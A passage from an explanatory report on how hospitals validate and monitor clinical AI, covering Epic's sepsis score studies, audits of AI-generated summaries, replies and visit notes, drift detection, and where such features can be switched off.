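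Singh and Epic disagreed more fundamentally about how to define sepsis. According to Singh, Epic had trained the model on cases that hospitals billed as sepsis, and had timed the onset by when the clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. A model trained that way learns to predict which patients doctors will recognise as having sepsis, and when. Singh did not accuse Epic of miscalculating, but said, "We differ in our definition of the onset and timing of sepsis." Epic's figures may well be right on its own definition, but a hospital that wants to treat sepsis earlier needs Singh's. Epic adopted the Sepsis-3 definition when it rebuilt the model.

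### Scoring the model before treatment began

Kamran and colleagues, also at Michigan, studied timing further. They evaluated the first version on 77,582 hospitalisations from 2018 to 2020, of which 3,766 involved sepsis. They did this three times with the same threshold of 6, cutting off the data at an earlier point each time.

| Scores included | AUC | Sensitivity | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
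| All, up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Only those before the patient met the sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Only those before the first sign of treatment | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

The signs of treatment were orders for antibiotics, fluids, blood cultures or a lactate test. In 85% of the sepsis cases, at least one of these orders came before the patient met the formal criteria. Much of the model's apparent skill therefore came from periods when a doctor had already acted. Kamran and colleagues call this label leakage and suspect that using antibiotic orders as a model input made the leakage worse.

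Leakage may not explain the whole fall in the last row, because any model has less data early in a stay. The typical sepsis patient had 22 orders on file at the first sign of treatment and 79 when the criteria were met. Kamran and colleagues also built a simple comparison model that used no clinicians' orders, only data such as vital signs, demographics and past visits. Its AUC fell from 0.60 to 0.51, while that of Epic's model fell from 0.62 to 0.47, so more than half of the drop might have occurred with any model. The cause matters less to a hospital deciding whether to turn on the alerts, because on this evidence the score gave Michigan's doctors no useful information before they had begun to act.

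A test in Houston had similar results. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) covered 145,885 visits in 2023 to two county emergency departments, where live alerts used a score threshold of 6. When alerts were judged by whether sepsis followed within six hours, sensitivity was 15%, and 8% of alerts were correct. Over the whole visit, sensitivity was 42%, and 31% of alerts were correct. The median warning time was zero minutes, and half of the alerts for patients with sepsis came after onset.

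### Whether the alerts help patients

How much an alert helps patients depends on how staff respond to it as well as on its accuracy. Epic's 2021 reply cited a study of about 11,500 patients that found lower mortality among those with sepsis, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*. This looks like the study that Cull and colleagues published in 2023 on 11,512 inpatient encounters at Prisma Health in South Carolina. The hospital first ran the model in the background, then turned on alerts at a threshold of 5. The study identified sepsis from diagnosis codes and found a sensitivity of 86%, with a third of alerts correct, far better than at Michigan. Among patients with sepsis, the odds of dying in hospital were 44% lower after the alerts began.

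Dutta and colleagues doubt that last figure. An alert campaign makes staff look harder for sepsis, so they diagnose and bill milder cases, and the death rate among "sepsis patients" falls even if nobody is saved. The study cannot rule this out because it had no group of patients treated at the same time without alerts. But a poor AUC elsewhere does not show that the alerts at Prisma Health were useless. Dutta and colleagues knew of no other study of the Epic model that showed a possible improvement in outcomes, so it remains unclear whether the alerts help patients.

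*Early clinical evaluation of a vendor developed pediatric artificial intelligence sepsis model* (2025) tested another vendor-built model and found modest gains in care. It covers two emergency departments of a large children's health system, with 268,102 visits before the alerts began and 331,061 after. The model performed less well than the vendor had reported. After the alerts began, children with sepsis got their first fluids about 17 minutes sooner and their first antibiotics about 10 minutes sooner, though the antibiotic difference was on the edge of statistical significance. Deaths within 30 days among children with sepsis fell from 6% (45 of 741) to under 5% (52 of 1,114), which could be chance. As at Prisma Health, this compares two periods, so other changes at the hospitals may explain some of the gain.

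### Epic's revised model

Epic's second version, released in 2022, combines many small decision trees instead of using one weighted formula. It defines sepsis by the Sepsis-3 criteria, and hospitals can retrain it on their own past patients.

The new version of the Epic sepsis score is clearly better than the old one. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested both versions on the same 227,091 encounters at four health systems, each of which had first tuned the new version to its own patients. The old version's AUC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84, and the new version's from 0.82 to 0.92. To compare the sites, they set each site's threshold so that the score caught 60% of cases.

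| Health system | Sepsis rate | Threshold needed | AUC | Alerts that were right | Median warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 4.1% | 14 | 0.82 | 13% | 7.3 hours |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 6.4% | 29 | 0.85 | 26% | 10.3 hours |
| Emory Healthcare, Atlanta | 3.5% | 37 | 0.90 | 25% | 1.9 hours |
| MetroHealth, Cleveland | 1.8% | 35 | 0.92 | 20% | 4.2 hours |

The thresholds alone are a strong reason to test the model locally. If Michigan had used Emory's threshold of 37, it would have missed well over 40% of its sepsis cases. MetroHealth had the best AUC of the four sites, but a smaller share of its alerts were correct than in Oregon because sepsis was much rarer at MetroHealth. A purchasing committee that ranked the sites by AUC would therefore misrank the burden of false alerts on nurses.

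One exclusion makes the results look better than they would on a ward. Epic advises hospitals to disregard scores from a patient's first hour if no complete blood count is back yet. Wong and colleagues therefore left out patients who met the sepsis criteria in that hour without a count, who made up 30% of sepsis cases at Michigan. Counting those cases as misses, as a patient would, lowers the sensitivity at Michigan from 60% to about 42%.

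The new version also does better at predicting sepsis before clinicians act on their own suspicions. Using only data from before the first order for antibiotics, lactate or a culture, its AUC in the four systems was still 0.80 to 0.90, and its predictions came a median of 1.4 to 7.1 hours ahead of that order. Dutta and colleagues likewise report no significant loss of performance when they removed scores from after treatment began, although in their Sepsis-3 analysis the AUC fell from 0.89 to 0.75 when they cut off the data at the first lactate order. The new version may still rely partly on clinicians' suspicions, but its AUC stayed well above the 0.47 to which the earlier version's fell.

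False alarms are still the main problem. Wong and colleagues calculated that, over a 12-hour horizon, staff would have to deal with 21 to 35 alerts for each case of sepsis. They recommend silencing repeat alerts, for example for eight hours after the first. When Tuttle and colleagues simulated this at Tufts, the AUC for individual scores dropped from 0.62 to 0.53. They suggest that an early false alarm can silence a later alert that matters. Silencing certainly reduces interruptions, which the AUC doesn't measure, but a hospital that adopts it should check how many true warnings it loses.

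Tufts had not retrained the model on its own patients, while the other tests used retrained versions. That may explain some of the difference in results, though nobody has yet published a comparison of retrained and unretrained versions on the same patients.

Epic told Wong and colleagues that 95 organisations, with 731 hospitals, were using the new version in August 2025 and that more than 100 organisations were still using the original. An auditor who reads that "the Epic sepsis model" has an AUC of 0.9 should ask which version the hospital runs.

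### How many hospitals run such tests

In January 2025, Paige Nong of the University of Minnesota and colleagues published the first detailed national figures on hospitals' use and testing of predictive models in Health Affairs, from a 2023 survey of 2,425 hospitals. Of these, 65% used predictive models. Nearly four in five of those hospitals had models from their EHR developer, and 24% had only those, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Not enough hospitals are testing their predictive AI models for accuracy, bias*. Among the hospitals using predictive models, 61% had tested models for accuracy on their own patients and 44% had tested for bias. About 40% of all the hospitals surveyed therefore both used predictive models and had tested them locally for accuracy.

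Testing was more common at hospitals that built their own models, had higher margins or belonged to a larger system. McDill (2025), in *New study analyzes hospitals' use of AI-assisted predictive tools*, quotes Nong's worry that poorer and rural hospitals buy models "off the shelf" that may suit a very different population. The hospitals that test least are therefore those where the vendor's figures are least likely to apply. The reasons Nong and colleagues suggest for not testing include cost, a lack of skills, no financial reward and a belief that nobody requires it, according to the Association of Health Care Journalists' *Hospitals don't always test AI for accuracy and bias, study says*.

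According to the federal health IT office's brief, ASTP (2025), the share of hospitals with predictive models that tested all or most of them for accuracy rose from 63% in 2023 to 71% in 2024, and the share that tested for bias rose from 44% to 57%. Including hospitals that tested only some models raises the 2024 accuracy figure to 82%, well above Nong's 61%. But Nong's figure is close to the 2023 share for all or most models, so the gap is probably due more to what the two sources count than to differences in hospital practice.

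None of these surveys asked how hospitals tested their models, so a hospital that compared a month of alerts with its billing codes could answer yes, just as Mass General Brigham could. In 2024, 15% of respondents did not know whether their hospital had tested its models for accuracy, although the survey went to the person at each hospital who knew most about its software.

### Epic's testing tools and how much independence they allow

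Epic gives hospitals much of what they need to validate the model locally. In 2021 it told Fierce Healthcare that administrators could see the original model's full formula and inputs on their own systems, and that customers could read its accuracy figures and training details on a company website. Customers can also read a document on how Epic developed the revised version. The software can run the model silently, and Epic recommends a threshold of 25 for a first evaluation. In 2024 Epic also released seismometer, open-source software that hospitals can use to evaluate models on their own data.

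A hospital can test the model itself because its own database holds the scores, laboratory results and deaths. Dutta and colleagues extracted the data with their own queries and chose the patients, the three definitions and the measures. Epic fixed the model's structure, inputs and training settings, while the hospital matched those inputs to its own data fields and trained the model on about 250,000 past visits.

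A hospital that retrains the model becomes partly its developer, so it has a stake in the result, and a test on its own patients is no longer strictly external. If it tests only against Sepsis-3, it is also using the definition that Epic trained the model to predict. Adding a second definition, as at Mass General Brigham, is an easy way to make the test somewhat more independent.

When the Michigan results came out, doctors at the University of California, San Francisco, and Kaiser Permanente warned in an editorial that more complex models might be impossible for hospitals to validate. That has not happened with the revised score, which is far more complex than the original and has had at least four outside tests. But those tests were done by university hospitals or systems with research staff, and a small hospital may also have too few sepsis cases. If it admits 2,000 patients a year and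 2% develop sepsis, it has 40 cases. If the score catches 24 of them, the sensitivity is 60%, but the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 45% to 75%. The hospital would need several years of records, or an agreement to pool records with similar hospitals, to tell whether a threshold works well or only appeared to by chance. It can count false alarms within a few weeks of running the score silently.

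## Checking drafted messages, chart summaries and visit notes

A hospital can test a sepsis score by counting how many flagged patients developed sepsis. Generated text has no such outcome to count and no single right version, so clinicians have to check it against the patient's record.

Generated text can contain invented details, often called hallucinations, and it can get real details wrong. It can also leave details out, which is harder to notice because the rest still reads well. When Stanford doctors piloted a discharge summary tool that Stanford had built, missing information was the most common problem, according to epocrates, a reference service for clinicians. Some of the missing events happened after the software wrote its overnight draft, and some of the missing results were in laboratory and pathology files outside the clinical notes. A better language model would not have helped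 in either case, because the software never gave the model those facts.

A test result can also go out of date quickly, because the vendor can switch models or rewrite the model's standing instructions, called the prompt, without telling the hospital. Changing the prompt alone can make a noticeable difference. At a large New York City health system, staff used 12% of drafted replies to patients before prompt changes and 20% afterwards, according to *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025).

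### How to audit generated text

The hospital first needs to save both the software's original drafts and the versions that clinicians signed, then draw a random sample of the drafts. Letting clinicians assess their own notes is easier but less reliable. The University of California, Davis, did this in 2024 with 31 physicians who had volunteered to try an AI scribe, software that writes the visit note from a recording. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026) reports that the hospital asked each physician to assess 20 notes, that most did fewer, and that the sample came to 356 of 7,545 notes. Filling in the assessment form took a median of 38 seconds, so the method is quick to repeat, but it depends on the doctor's memory of the visit and willingness to find fault.

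A more thorough method is to have clinicians who did not treat the patient split each text into single statements and check each one against the chart. To catch omissions, they should read the chart first and list the facts any good summary would include. The table shows how they might mark a summary of an imaginary patient's stay. Harm is graded from 0 to 5, as at Davis, and a 5 means a risk of serious and imminent harm if nobody corrects the error.

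| Summary | Chart | Mark | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Admitted with pneumonia | The same | Supported | None |
| Has diabetes | No mention of diabetes | Invented | 4 |
| Takes a blood thinner daily | Doctor stopped it on day two after a bleed | Wrong | 5 |
| Clinic visit in two weeks | Clinic visit in three weeks | Wrong | 1 |
| (nothing) | Scan found a lung nodule that needs a repeat scan | Omitted | 4 |

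A reviewer who checked only the sentences in the summary would miss the lung nodule.

Grading errors by harm matters because a count alone can make a tool seem more or less dangerous than it is. *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries* (2025) tested GPT-4, now an old model, on 100 emergency visits. Only a third of its summaries were free of errors, but the average harm score was 0.57 out of 7, and three errors scored 4 or more.

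Two reviewers should mark some of the same texts independently, to show whether they mean the same thing by an error. The share of statements on which they agree can mislead, because most statements are correct. If each reviewer marked 5% of statements as errors at random, they would still agree on about 90% of them. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (*a* − *e*) / (1 − *e*),

where *a* is the observed agreement and *e* is the agreement expected from chance. If the two reviewers agree on 92% of statements and chance alone would give 90.5%, kappa is about 0.16, not far above the 0 of pure guesswork. They then need to compare their marks and write clearer rules before they go on.

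Doctors' own summaries contain errors too, so the sample should include some of them, and reviewers should not know who wrote each summary. Healthcare Innovation reports that in a comparison of 100 hospital stays, the language model's summaries had more omissions and inaccuracies than the doctors', but the doctors' summaries were just as likely to include details that the notes did not support. The researchers suggest that some doctors may have known things not yet written in the notes. Reviewers therefore need a way to mark statements that are absent from the chart but may be true.

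The Coalition for Health AI's *Testing and Evaluation (T&E) Framework* recommends a ready-made scoring form, PDQI-9, for discharge summaries. CU Anschutz's *Evaluating AI in clinical summarization* describes PDSQI-9, a version for AI summaries that Epic staff helped university researchers develop. Epic has also added a tool for assessing summaries to its free testing software. These forms are useful for comparing the overall quality of texts, but an average score can hide one dangerous sentence. A hospital that uses the vendor's testing tool should also have its own clinicians mark some of the same texts by hand.

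The hospital should keep a fixed set of past charts and rerun it through the feature after every update. Monthly reruns would also help catch changes the vendor did not announce. Reviewers should compare error rates rather than wording, because the wording may change even when the software has not.

### How many texts to read

Suppose reviewers read 300 randomly chosen summaries and find no serious error. If the true rate of serious errors is *p*, the chance of drawing 300 clean summaries is (1 − *p*)^300. At a rate of 1% that chance is just under 5%, so the health system can be 95% confident that the rate is at most about 1%. If it generates 100,000 summaries a month, up to about 1,000 of them could still contain a serious error.

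In general, after *n* clean texts, the upper limit is roughly 3/*n*. Lowering the limit to 0.1% takes about 3,000 clean summaries, or 500 hours of clinicians' time at ten minutes each. One serious error among the 300 would raise the limit from 1% to about 1.6%.

The calculation assumes that reviewers catch every serious error. If they catch only half, the true rate could still be about 2% even when they find no serious errors in 300 summaries. Reading extra summaries of the riskiest cases, such as long stays or patients on blood thinners, finds more errors for the same effort. The hospital has to report those cases separately, or its overall error rate will look too high.

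Software can check far more text than clinicians can, but clinicians still need to read a random sample of the statements it passed, as well as those it flagged, to find out what it misses.

### Epic's summaries at Mount Sinai

Bodanki, Capone and colleagues at Mount Sinai in New York audited Epic IP Insights, which summarises hospital charts, and posted a preprint in August 2026. According to Yesil Science's *Hospital AI Tool Hallucinates Twelve Percent of Time* (2026), the study covers 706 summaries from 445 patient encounters across seven hospitals. The researchers built a detector that split each summary into single facts and judged whether the model had made them up. They developed it on 30 summaries, compared it with physicians' judgement on another five, and ran it on the remaining 671. It flagged 11.79% of 40,452 facts as hallucinations, or about seven of the 60 facts in an average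 summary.

The detector agreed with the physicians on 96.95% of the 295 facts in the five test summaries and disagreed on nine. If those summaries were typical, the true error rate would be nearer 9% if all nine were false alarms, and nearer 15% if all nine were errors the detector had missed. Either figure is high, although five summaries are little evidence that the detector was reliable on 671. The rate also counts a wrong date the same as a wrong drug, so it does not show how many patients were at risk.

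On average, the summary tool used 5.8% of each patient's available notes. Yesil Science calls this cherry-picking, which may be too harsh, because hospital charts contain many routine and copied notes that a good summary would skip. But at that rate, a summary for a patient with 200 notes would draw on about 12 and miss a drug reaction recorded only in one of the other 188. An auditor should ask the vendor how the software picks notes and test it on the longest charts.

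The researchers also had the tool summarise the same records again and compared 385 pairs of summaries. Only 32.7% of the pairs had identical wording and 37.9% had the same meaning. Both versions might be accurate but include different facts, so two clinicians looking after the same patient could be working from different accounts.

In a survey, 97.8% of clinicians found the tool easy to use, but 46.1% used it frequently, 45.3% expected it to make them more efficient, and 45.9% were comfortable relying on it with little checking. Given the error rate, the majority who were not comfortable doing so seem to have been right.

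### Drafted replies to patients

*A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) covers 23 studies of drafted replies. Clinicians often rated the drafts as highly as human replies, and as more empathetic. In live use, though, staff ignored most drafts, using 12% to 20% of them in three early studies. Use in one of those studies later rose to 36%, after the hospital added nurses to the trial. In that study, staff sent only 2.6% of drafts with little or no editing.

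In a simulation with 100 made-up messages from cancer patients, about 7% of GPT-4's drafts carried a risk of severe harm or death. A draft that nobody sends cannot hurt a patient, so low use limits this harm, but staff still have to read each draft before they discard it. The New York system described in *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* generated drafts for every message, including the 80% that received no reply.

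Biro and colleagues (2025) gave 20 primary care doctors 18 drafted replies to fictitious patients and asked them to review and edit each one. Four drafts contained a serious error, according to Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages*. One had a misspelt drug name and another had outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination. A third missed urgent signs of a blood clot. The last misidentified diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, as a child's stomach bug.

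At least 65% of the doctors missed each error, and 35% to 45% sent each flawed draft unedited. Only five of the 20 caught the child's ketoacidosis, and only one caught all four errors. Afterwards, 90% said they trusted the AI's performance and 75% thought the drafts were safe.

The percentages are rough because the study included only 20 doctors and four errors. Doctors may also be more careful with real patients they know. On the other hand, more than a fifth of these drafts were flawed, and the researchers suspect that people pay less attention when errors are rare. If they are right, a better model could make reviewers worse at catching the remaining errors.

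### Visit notes

In an independent test by the Veterans Health Administration, researchers gave recordings of five acted primary care visits to 11 AI scribes and 18 clinicians. Thirty raters scored the notes without knowing who had written them, according to UW Medicine's *AI scribe tools produce lower quality medical notes compared to human clinicians* (2026). The clinicians' notes scored higher for all five visits. epocrates' *AI ambient dictation falls short of human notes in primary care* (2026) reports that the gap was widest for a back pain visit with background noise, where clinicians averaged 43.8 out of 50 and the scribes 20.3. For chest pain, clinicians averaged 42.2 and the scribes 34.8.

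The clinicians were probably more careful than they would be at the end of a busy clinic, since they were writing for a test and had no patients waiting. But the scribes' weakness with noise matters in practice, because consulting rooms are often noisy.

In a 2025 test of five AI scribes, a team led by Taylor Anderson of Oregon Health & Science University found an average of three errors per case with the potential for moderate to severe harm. Anderson told Federal Practitioner, a medical publication, that quality varies a good deal between vendors. But hospitals cannot use the test to choose a scribe, because the researchers' contracts prevented them from interpreting the results for specific vendors, The Hospitalist reports. The federal rule against gag clauses would not help where a scribe's maker has no certified health IT.

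At Davis, 18% of the notes left out something that the physician would have included, 11.5% contained invented information and 9.3% wrongly included or misattributed something from the conversation. Most of these errors were minor, but 19 notes (5.3%) had at least one that could cause serious harm if nobody corrected it. One note included an instruction for a patient with ankle pain to start aspirin, which the doctor had not planned.

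AI scribes can copy an interpreter's mistakes into the visit note. *Propagation of Interpreter Errors by Ambient AI Scribes* tested two vendors' scribes on simulated visits in which an interpreter made 20 mistakes. One scribe carried 11 of them into the note and the other 12. Ten of the mistakes were in interpreting the patient's words, and of these the scribes carried over eight and ten respectively. A doctor who does not speak the patient's language would struggle to notice these errors. An auditor who checks the note against only the English half of the conversation would miss them too, so a hospital needs a reviewer who understands both languages.

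Epic now has its own scribe, AI Charting. According to Epic, it drafts the note and queues orders based on the conversation, so an audit has to check both.

### What a clinician's review catches

Vendors and hospitals treat the clinician who signs the text as the main safeguard. Healthcare Dive reports that Epic requires clinicians to review AI Charting's drafts and suggested orders. Memorial Hermann (2026), a Houston health system, says its clinicians review and edit each message that Epic's software drafts to explain test results.

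Review removes many errors. In notes produced by speech recognition software, it cut clinically significant errors from 63.6% to 7.8%, according to *For the record*, a review of voice technology in health care. *Doctors Miss AI Errors in Emergency Discharge Summaries* (Yesil, 2026) reports a similar result from a randomised trial at a children's emergency department, which compared 59 conventional discharge documents with 58 that a language model had drafted on the hospital's own computers. Clinicians edited 48 of the 58 drafts and removed 18 of the model's 22 unsupported additions. No final record in either group had an error that the reviewers rated as seriously consequential. With only 58 records, though, the same calculation as before shows that the true rate could be as high as about 5%.

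The same clinicians corrected only 6 of 22 abbreviations that the model had spelled out wrongly. It is easy to miss a plausible but wrong phrase in place of a familiar abbreviation. The doctors in Biro's study missed most errors even though their only task was to review the drafts.

Small, Austrian and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Hospital Course Summarization by an Electronic Health Record-Based Large Language Model*, tested this with an EHR feature at NYU Langone Health. Residents spent ten minutes reading each chart and then three minutes editing two accounts of the stay, one by a physician and one by the model, without knowing which was which. They changed 31.5% of the model's text and 44.8% of the physician's. Senior doctors then compared the edited versions and found them about equal overall. They found the model's version more complete, but it had more invented details that the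 residents had not removed. Three minutes is an artificial limit, though it may not be far from what a busy resident would spend. The research team included an Epic employee, which makes the unfavourable finding a little more convincing.

Clinicians who review and sign drafts catch some errors but miss others, and a hospital can estimate how many remain. If 5% of drafts contain a serious error and reviewers miss 65% of those errors, just over 3% of the signed texts will still contain one. To measure its own miss rate, the hospital can plant known errors in test drafts, as Biro and colleagues did, or compare saved drafts with the signed versions.

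Edit counts are a poor substitute for checking the drafts. Epic and its customers track how many changes clinicians make to drafts, according to Healthcare Dive, but a low count could mean that the drafts are good or that nobody is reading them. At Davis, physicians left 143 of 960 notes unedited, and the average share of words changed ranged from 1.9% for one physician to 69.3% for another. If physicians had been equally likely to leave flawed and clean notes unedited, about 0.8% of notes, or 60 of the pilot's 7,545, would have gone into the record with a serious error and no edits. Doctors presumably edit more when they see a mistake, so the real number of such notes is probably lower, but some edited notes would also have kept errors.

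Careful review takes up much of the time the feature is supposed to save. TechTarget's *AI-drafted patient portal messages save 7% on response times* reports a saving of about 20 seconds per reply at NYU, which reviewing and editing may cancel out. In one of the studies that Hu and colleagues reviewed, doctors with drafts spent longer reading, took as long to reply and sent longer messages. C4TBH's *AI-drafted patient portal messages increase physician editing time* reports that Dartmouth researchers, who tested general-purpose models rather than a vendor's feature, found that editing a draft can take longer than writing the reply from scratch. In the simulations that *For the record* cites, clinicians spent an average of 4.5 minutes editing each visit note.

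Clinicians tend to overestimate how much time these tools save. In the Stanford pilot, more than 65% thought the discharge summary tool saved them time, and nearly a third estimated over 15 minutes per summary. The measured saving averaged 2.9 minutes and was not statistically significant, TechTarget reports. Clinicians' burnout scores did fall, so the tool may still be worth having. A better measurement for a feature inside the EHR may come from a randomised trial with 284 outpatient physicians, which began in February 2026 according to Syfrah, a website that copies trial registries.

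Most clinicians don't have time to check everything. At five seconds each, verifying the 60 facts in an average Mount Sinai summary would take a doctor five minutes, and looking up each one in the chart would take far longer. Epic's outpatient summaries refer the reader to the notes where specific details appear, according to the company's *AI for Clinicians*. These references make statements much quicker to check, but the doctor still has to read the chart to find omissions.

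## Monitoring a live feature and switching it off

A feature that passed its tests can get worse after launch when the patients, the way staff record data, or the underlying software changes. Researchers call this dataset shift, or drift. A hospital can check for drift by measuring the feature's performance regularly, or it can wait for staff to report problems.

### Why performance changes after launch

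Sometimes the patients change, for example when a city hospital takes over rural clinics or a new disease arrives. *Supplement to "The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence"*, by Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues, describes a model for predicting rheumatoid arthritis outcomes whose AUC was 0.91 at the university hospital that supplied its data and 0.74 at a public hospital. A merger could bring patients like those at the public hospital to the university hospital.

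Drift can also be slow. *Evaluation of domain generalization and adaptation on improving model robustness* describes a sepsis model trained on intensive care patients from 2008 to 2010 and then applied to patients from 2017 to 2019. Per 100 patients, 11 of whom had sepsis, it missed one more case and raised seven more false alarms than in the earlier period. Nurses and doctors would probably not notice a decline spread over nine years.

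Changes in coding are more abrupt. In 2015 US hospitals moved from the ICD-9 list of diagnosis codes to ICD-10. Finlayson and colleagues cite a study of insurance claims from 18 million adults in which one in six diagnostic categories became at least 20% more or less common overnight, although nobody's health had changed. *AI Gone Astray* (2022) rebuilt sepsis models from two companies, Epic and Dascena, using the published lists of inputs, and ran them on years of intensive care records. The AUC of the models with Epic's inputs fell by 0.08 to 0.20 over time, largely because of the new codes. The AUC of those with Dascena's inputs fell by only 0.02 to 0.05. These were copies of the companies' models, and a hospital that retrained its model might have avoided much of the loss.

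Payment rules can have a similar effect. When Medicare introduced new sepsis codes and payment categories, recorded cases of severe sepsis nearly tripled and the recorded death rate fell. A hospital that uses billing codes to check its sepsis score could see the score's measured sensitivity change after such a reform, even if the model and the patients stayed the same.

A software update can make a model less reliable by changing how the record stores a measurement. In another of Finlayson and colleagues' examples, a model that predicted deaths in intensive care suddenly got worse when the hospital replaced its data management software, because the new software recorded the same measurements slightly differently. The researchers fixed the problem by changing how they prepared the data.

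Staff also change how they work in response to the feature, which can alter its later scores. Many models treat a laboratory order as a sign of illness, whatever the result. If a hospital responds to sepsis alerts by adding a lactate test to its standard admission orders, patients who get the test routinely may score higher. According to *Diagnostic suspicion bias and machine learning*, a model may also give a patient a low score just because nobody has ordered tests, and a reassured doctor may then put off ordering them. The paper describes this risk as theoretical, but it would be hard to detect because the delay would look like an ordinary late diagnosis.

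### Michigan turns off its sepsis alerts

In spring 2020 Michigan Medicine was using the first version of Epic's sepsis score, with an alert threshold of 6. Three to four weeks after the first COVID-19 admission, nurses were reporting far more alerts than they could handle. The hospital's committee on clinical AI, chaired by Karandeep Singh, turned the alerts off that April. *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* (Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2021), a letter that Singh co-wrote, attributes the extra alerts to dataset shift. Fever had been a useful sign of bacterial sepsis, but many patients now had fevers caused by a virus.

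In *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021) checked whether the nurses were right about the number of alerts. They used scores from Michigan and three other health systems and counted at most one alert per patient per day.

| Week | Patients in hospital | Alerts per day | Alerts per 100 patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three weeks before the first COVID-19 case | 10,159 | 953 | 9.4 |
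| Week of the first case | 9,830 | 921 | 9.4 |
| One week after | 8,593 | 911 | 10.6 |
| Two weeks after | 6,861 | 1,042 | 15.2 |
| Three weeks after | 6,634 | 1,363 | 20.5 |
| Four weeks after | 6,475 | 1,478 | 22.8 |

Hospitals had cancelled planned operations, so the remaining patients were sicker on average. That would raise the share of patients with an alert, but not the total number of alerts. The 410 extra alerts a day by the third week must have come from patients who were sicker than usual or whom the model misjudged. Wong and colleagues did not measure accuracy, so they cannot tell which. Finlayson and colleagues call the Michigan alerts spurious without giving an error rate. The decision to switch the alerts off may have been sound even if they were accurate, since accurate alerts are of little use when nurses have no time to answer them, and hospitals had designed their responses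 for bacterial sepsis.

Finlayson and colleagues write that the committee decommissioned the model, while Wong and colleagues write that the hospital paused its alerts. "Paused" seems more accurate, because Wong and colleagues' data run to April 25, apparently past the shutdown, so the software probably kept calculating scores that nurses no longer saw. In the University of Michigan's *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike*, published with the results, Singh describes the threshold of 6 as one the hospital still uses, which suggests that the alerts had returned by late 2021.

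### What to measure, how often, and when to act

Michigan acted on nurses' complaints, but tracking alerts per patient could have revealed the problem earlier. In the eight weeks before the first case, the 24 hospitals averaged 9.0 alerts per 100 patients, with a weekly standard deviation of 0.43. A common rule is to investigate any figure more than three standard deviations from the average, which puts the upper limit here at 10.3. The rate reached 10.6 in the week that began seven days after the first case. A hospital with these numbers would have known at the end of that week, one to two weeks before Michigan turned off its alerts. The total number of alerts would have crossed its own limit two weeks later than the rate did, because the wards were emptying. A single hospital's figures vary more than the pooled ones, so it would need wider limits.

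Counting alerts is quick because nobody has to know which patients had sepsis, but measuring accuracy takes longer. If a hospital has 50 sepsis cases a month and its score catches 60% of them on average, the monthly result will usually fall between 46% and 74% by chance alone, so a month at 50% is weak evidence that the score has got worse. With three months of cases, the range narrows to between 52% and 68%. Small hospitals may have too few cases even for a first test, so they have to rely more on alert counts and staff reports.

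For a sepsis score, a plan might look like this. The triggers are examples, and each hospital would set its own before launch.

| Measure | How often | Trigger | First response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alerts per 100 patients | Weekly, or daily in a crisis | Outside the usual range | Find out what changed, and read a sample of charts |
| Missing or unusual input data | Daily, and after every software update | A sudden jump | Check how the record's fields feed the model, and hide the score if they are wrong |
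| Sensitivity and share of alerts that are correct | Every three months | Below the minimum set at launch | Change the threshold or retrain the model |
| Calibration | Every three months | Predicted risks well above or below actual rates | Recalibrate the model |
| What staff do after an alert | Monthly | Staff dismiss nearly all alerts | Raise the threshold, or ask whether the alert is needed |
| Staff reports | As they arrive | Several similar reports in a week | Review the cases within a day |

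Finlayson and colleagues recommend many of these checks. They also ask hospitals to make reporting easy and to tell people what came of the problems they reported. People who hear nothing back tend to stop reporting, and the hospital loses its fastest source of information about failures that no one thought to measure.

Hospitals have little guidance on choosing the triggers. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy and Trustworthy* (2025), a review of ways to detect and correct failing models, notes that most studies of monitoring use private hospital data and that standard benchmarks are scarce. A hospital therefore cannot easily check whether a monitoring tool would have caught an earlier failure at another hospital.

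### Where a feature can be stopped

The speeds below are rough estimates. They assume that the customer knows whom to call.

| Level | Who holds the switch | Speed | What breaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| One user | The user, if the settings allow it | Seconds | Colleagues may assume that this person still sees the output |
| One department | The hospital's EHR staff | Hours to days | Patients lose or gain the feature when they change wards |
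| The whole institution | The EHR staff, usually after a committee decides | Hours to days | Any routine that starts with the output, such as a rapid response team's daily list |
| The licence | Executives and lawyers | Months, or at renewal | Other features in the same package |
| The vendor's central service | The vendor | Minutes to hours | Every customer loses the feature, including those it served well |
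| A regulator's order | The regulator, where it has authority over the product | Weeks to years | The feature disappears from the market, or the vendor has to change it |

Individual users often cannot override an AI feature's output. Advisory Board (2024) reports a 2024 survey by a nurses' union in which 40% of nurses at sites with automated predictions about patients said they could not change a score to reflect their own judgment. The union opposes much of this technology, so its members may not be typical. Still, a nurse who cannot change a wrong score can only ignore it, and the next nurse will see the same score.

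Nurses at one hospital threatened to picket over Clairvia, software that rates how much nursing care each patient needs. According to the magazine of their union, National Nurses United, management responded with a memo stating that only a registered nurse could make the final decision on staffing, though the hospital kept using the software.

Cancelling the licence is a poor way to switch off a feature in an emergency. A hospital may have bought the feature as part of a bundle, and replacing a bank's whole core platform is slow and expensive. The threat of cancelling matters more at renewal, when a customer can ask for the right to turn off individual features and stop paying for them.

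The vendor's switch protects the most people fastest, but customers cannot use it. A hospital that discovers a dangerous error can turn off its own copy and warn the vendor, but other hospitals stay exposed until the vendor acts or tells them. The switch can also hurt a customer that wants to keep a feature, for example when the vendor withdraws an old model version before a hospital has tested the new one.

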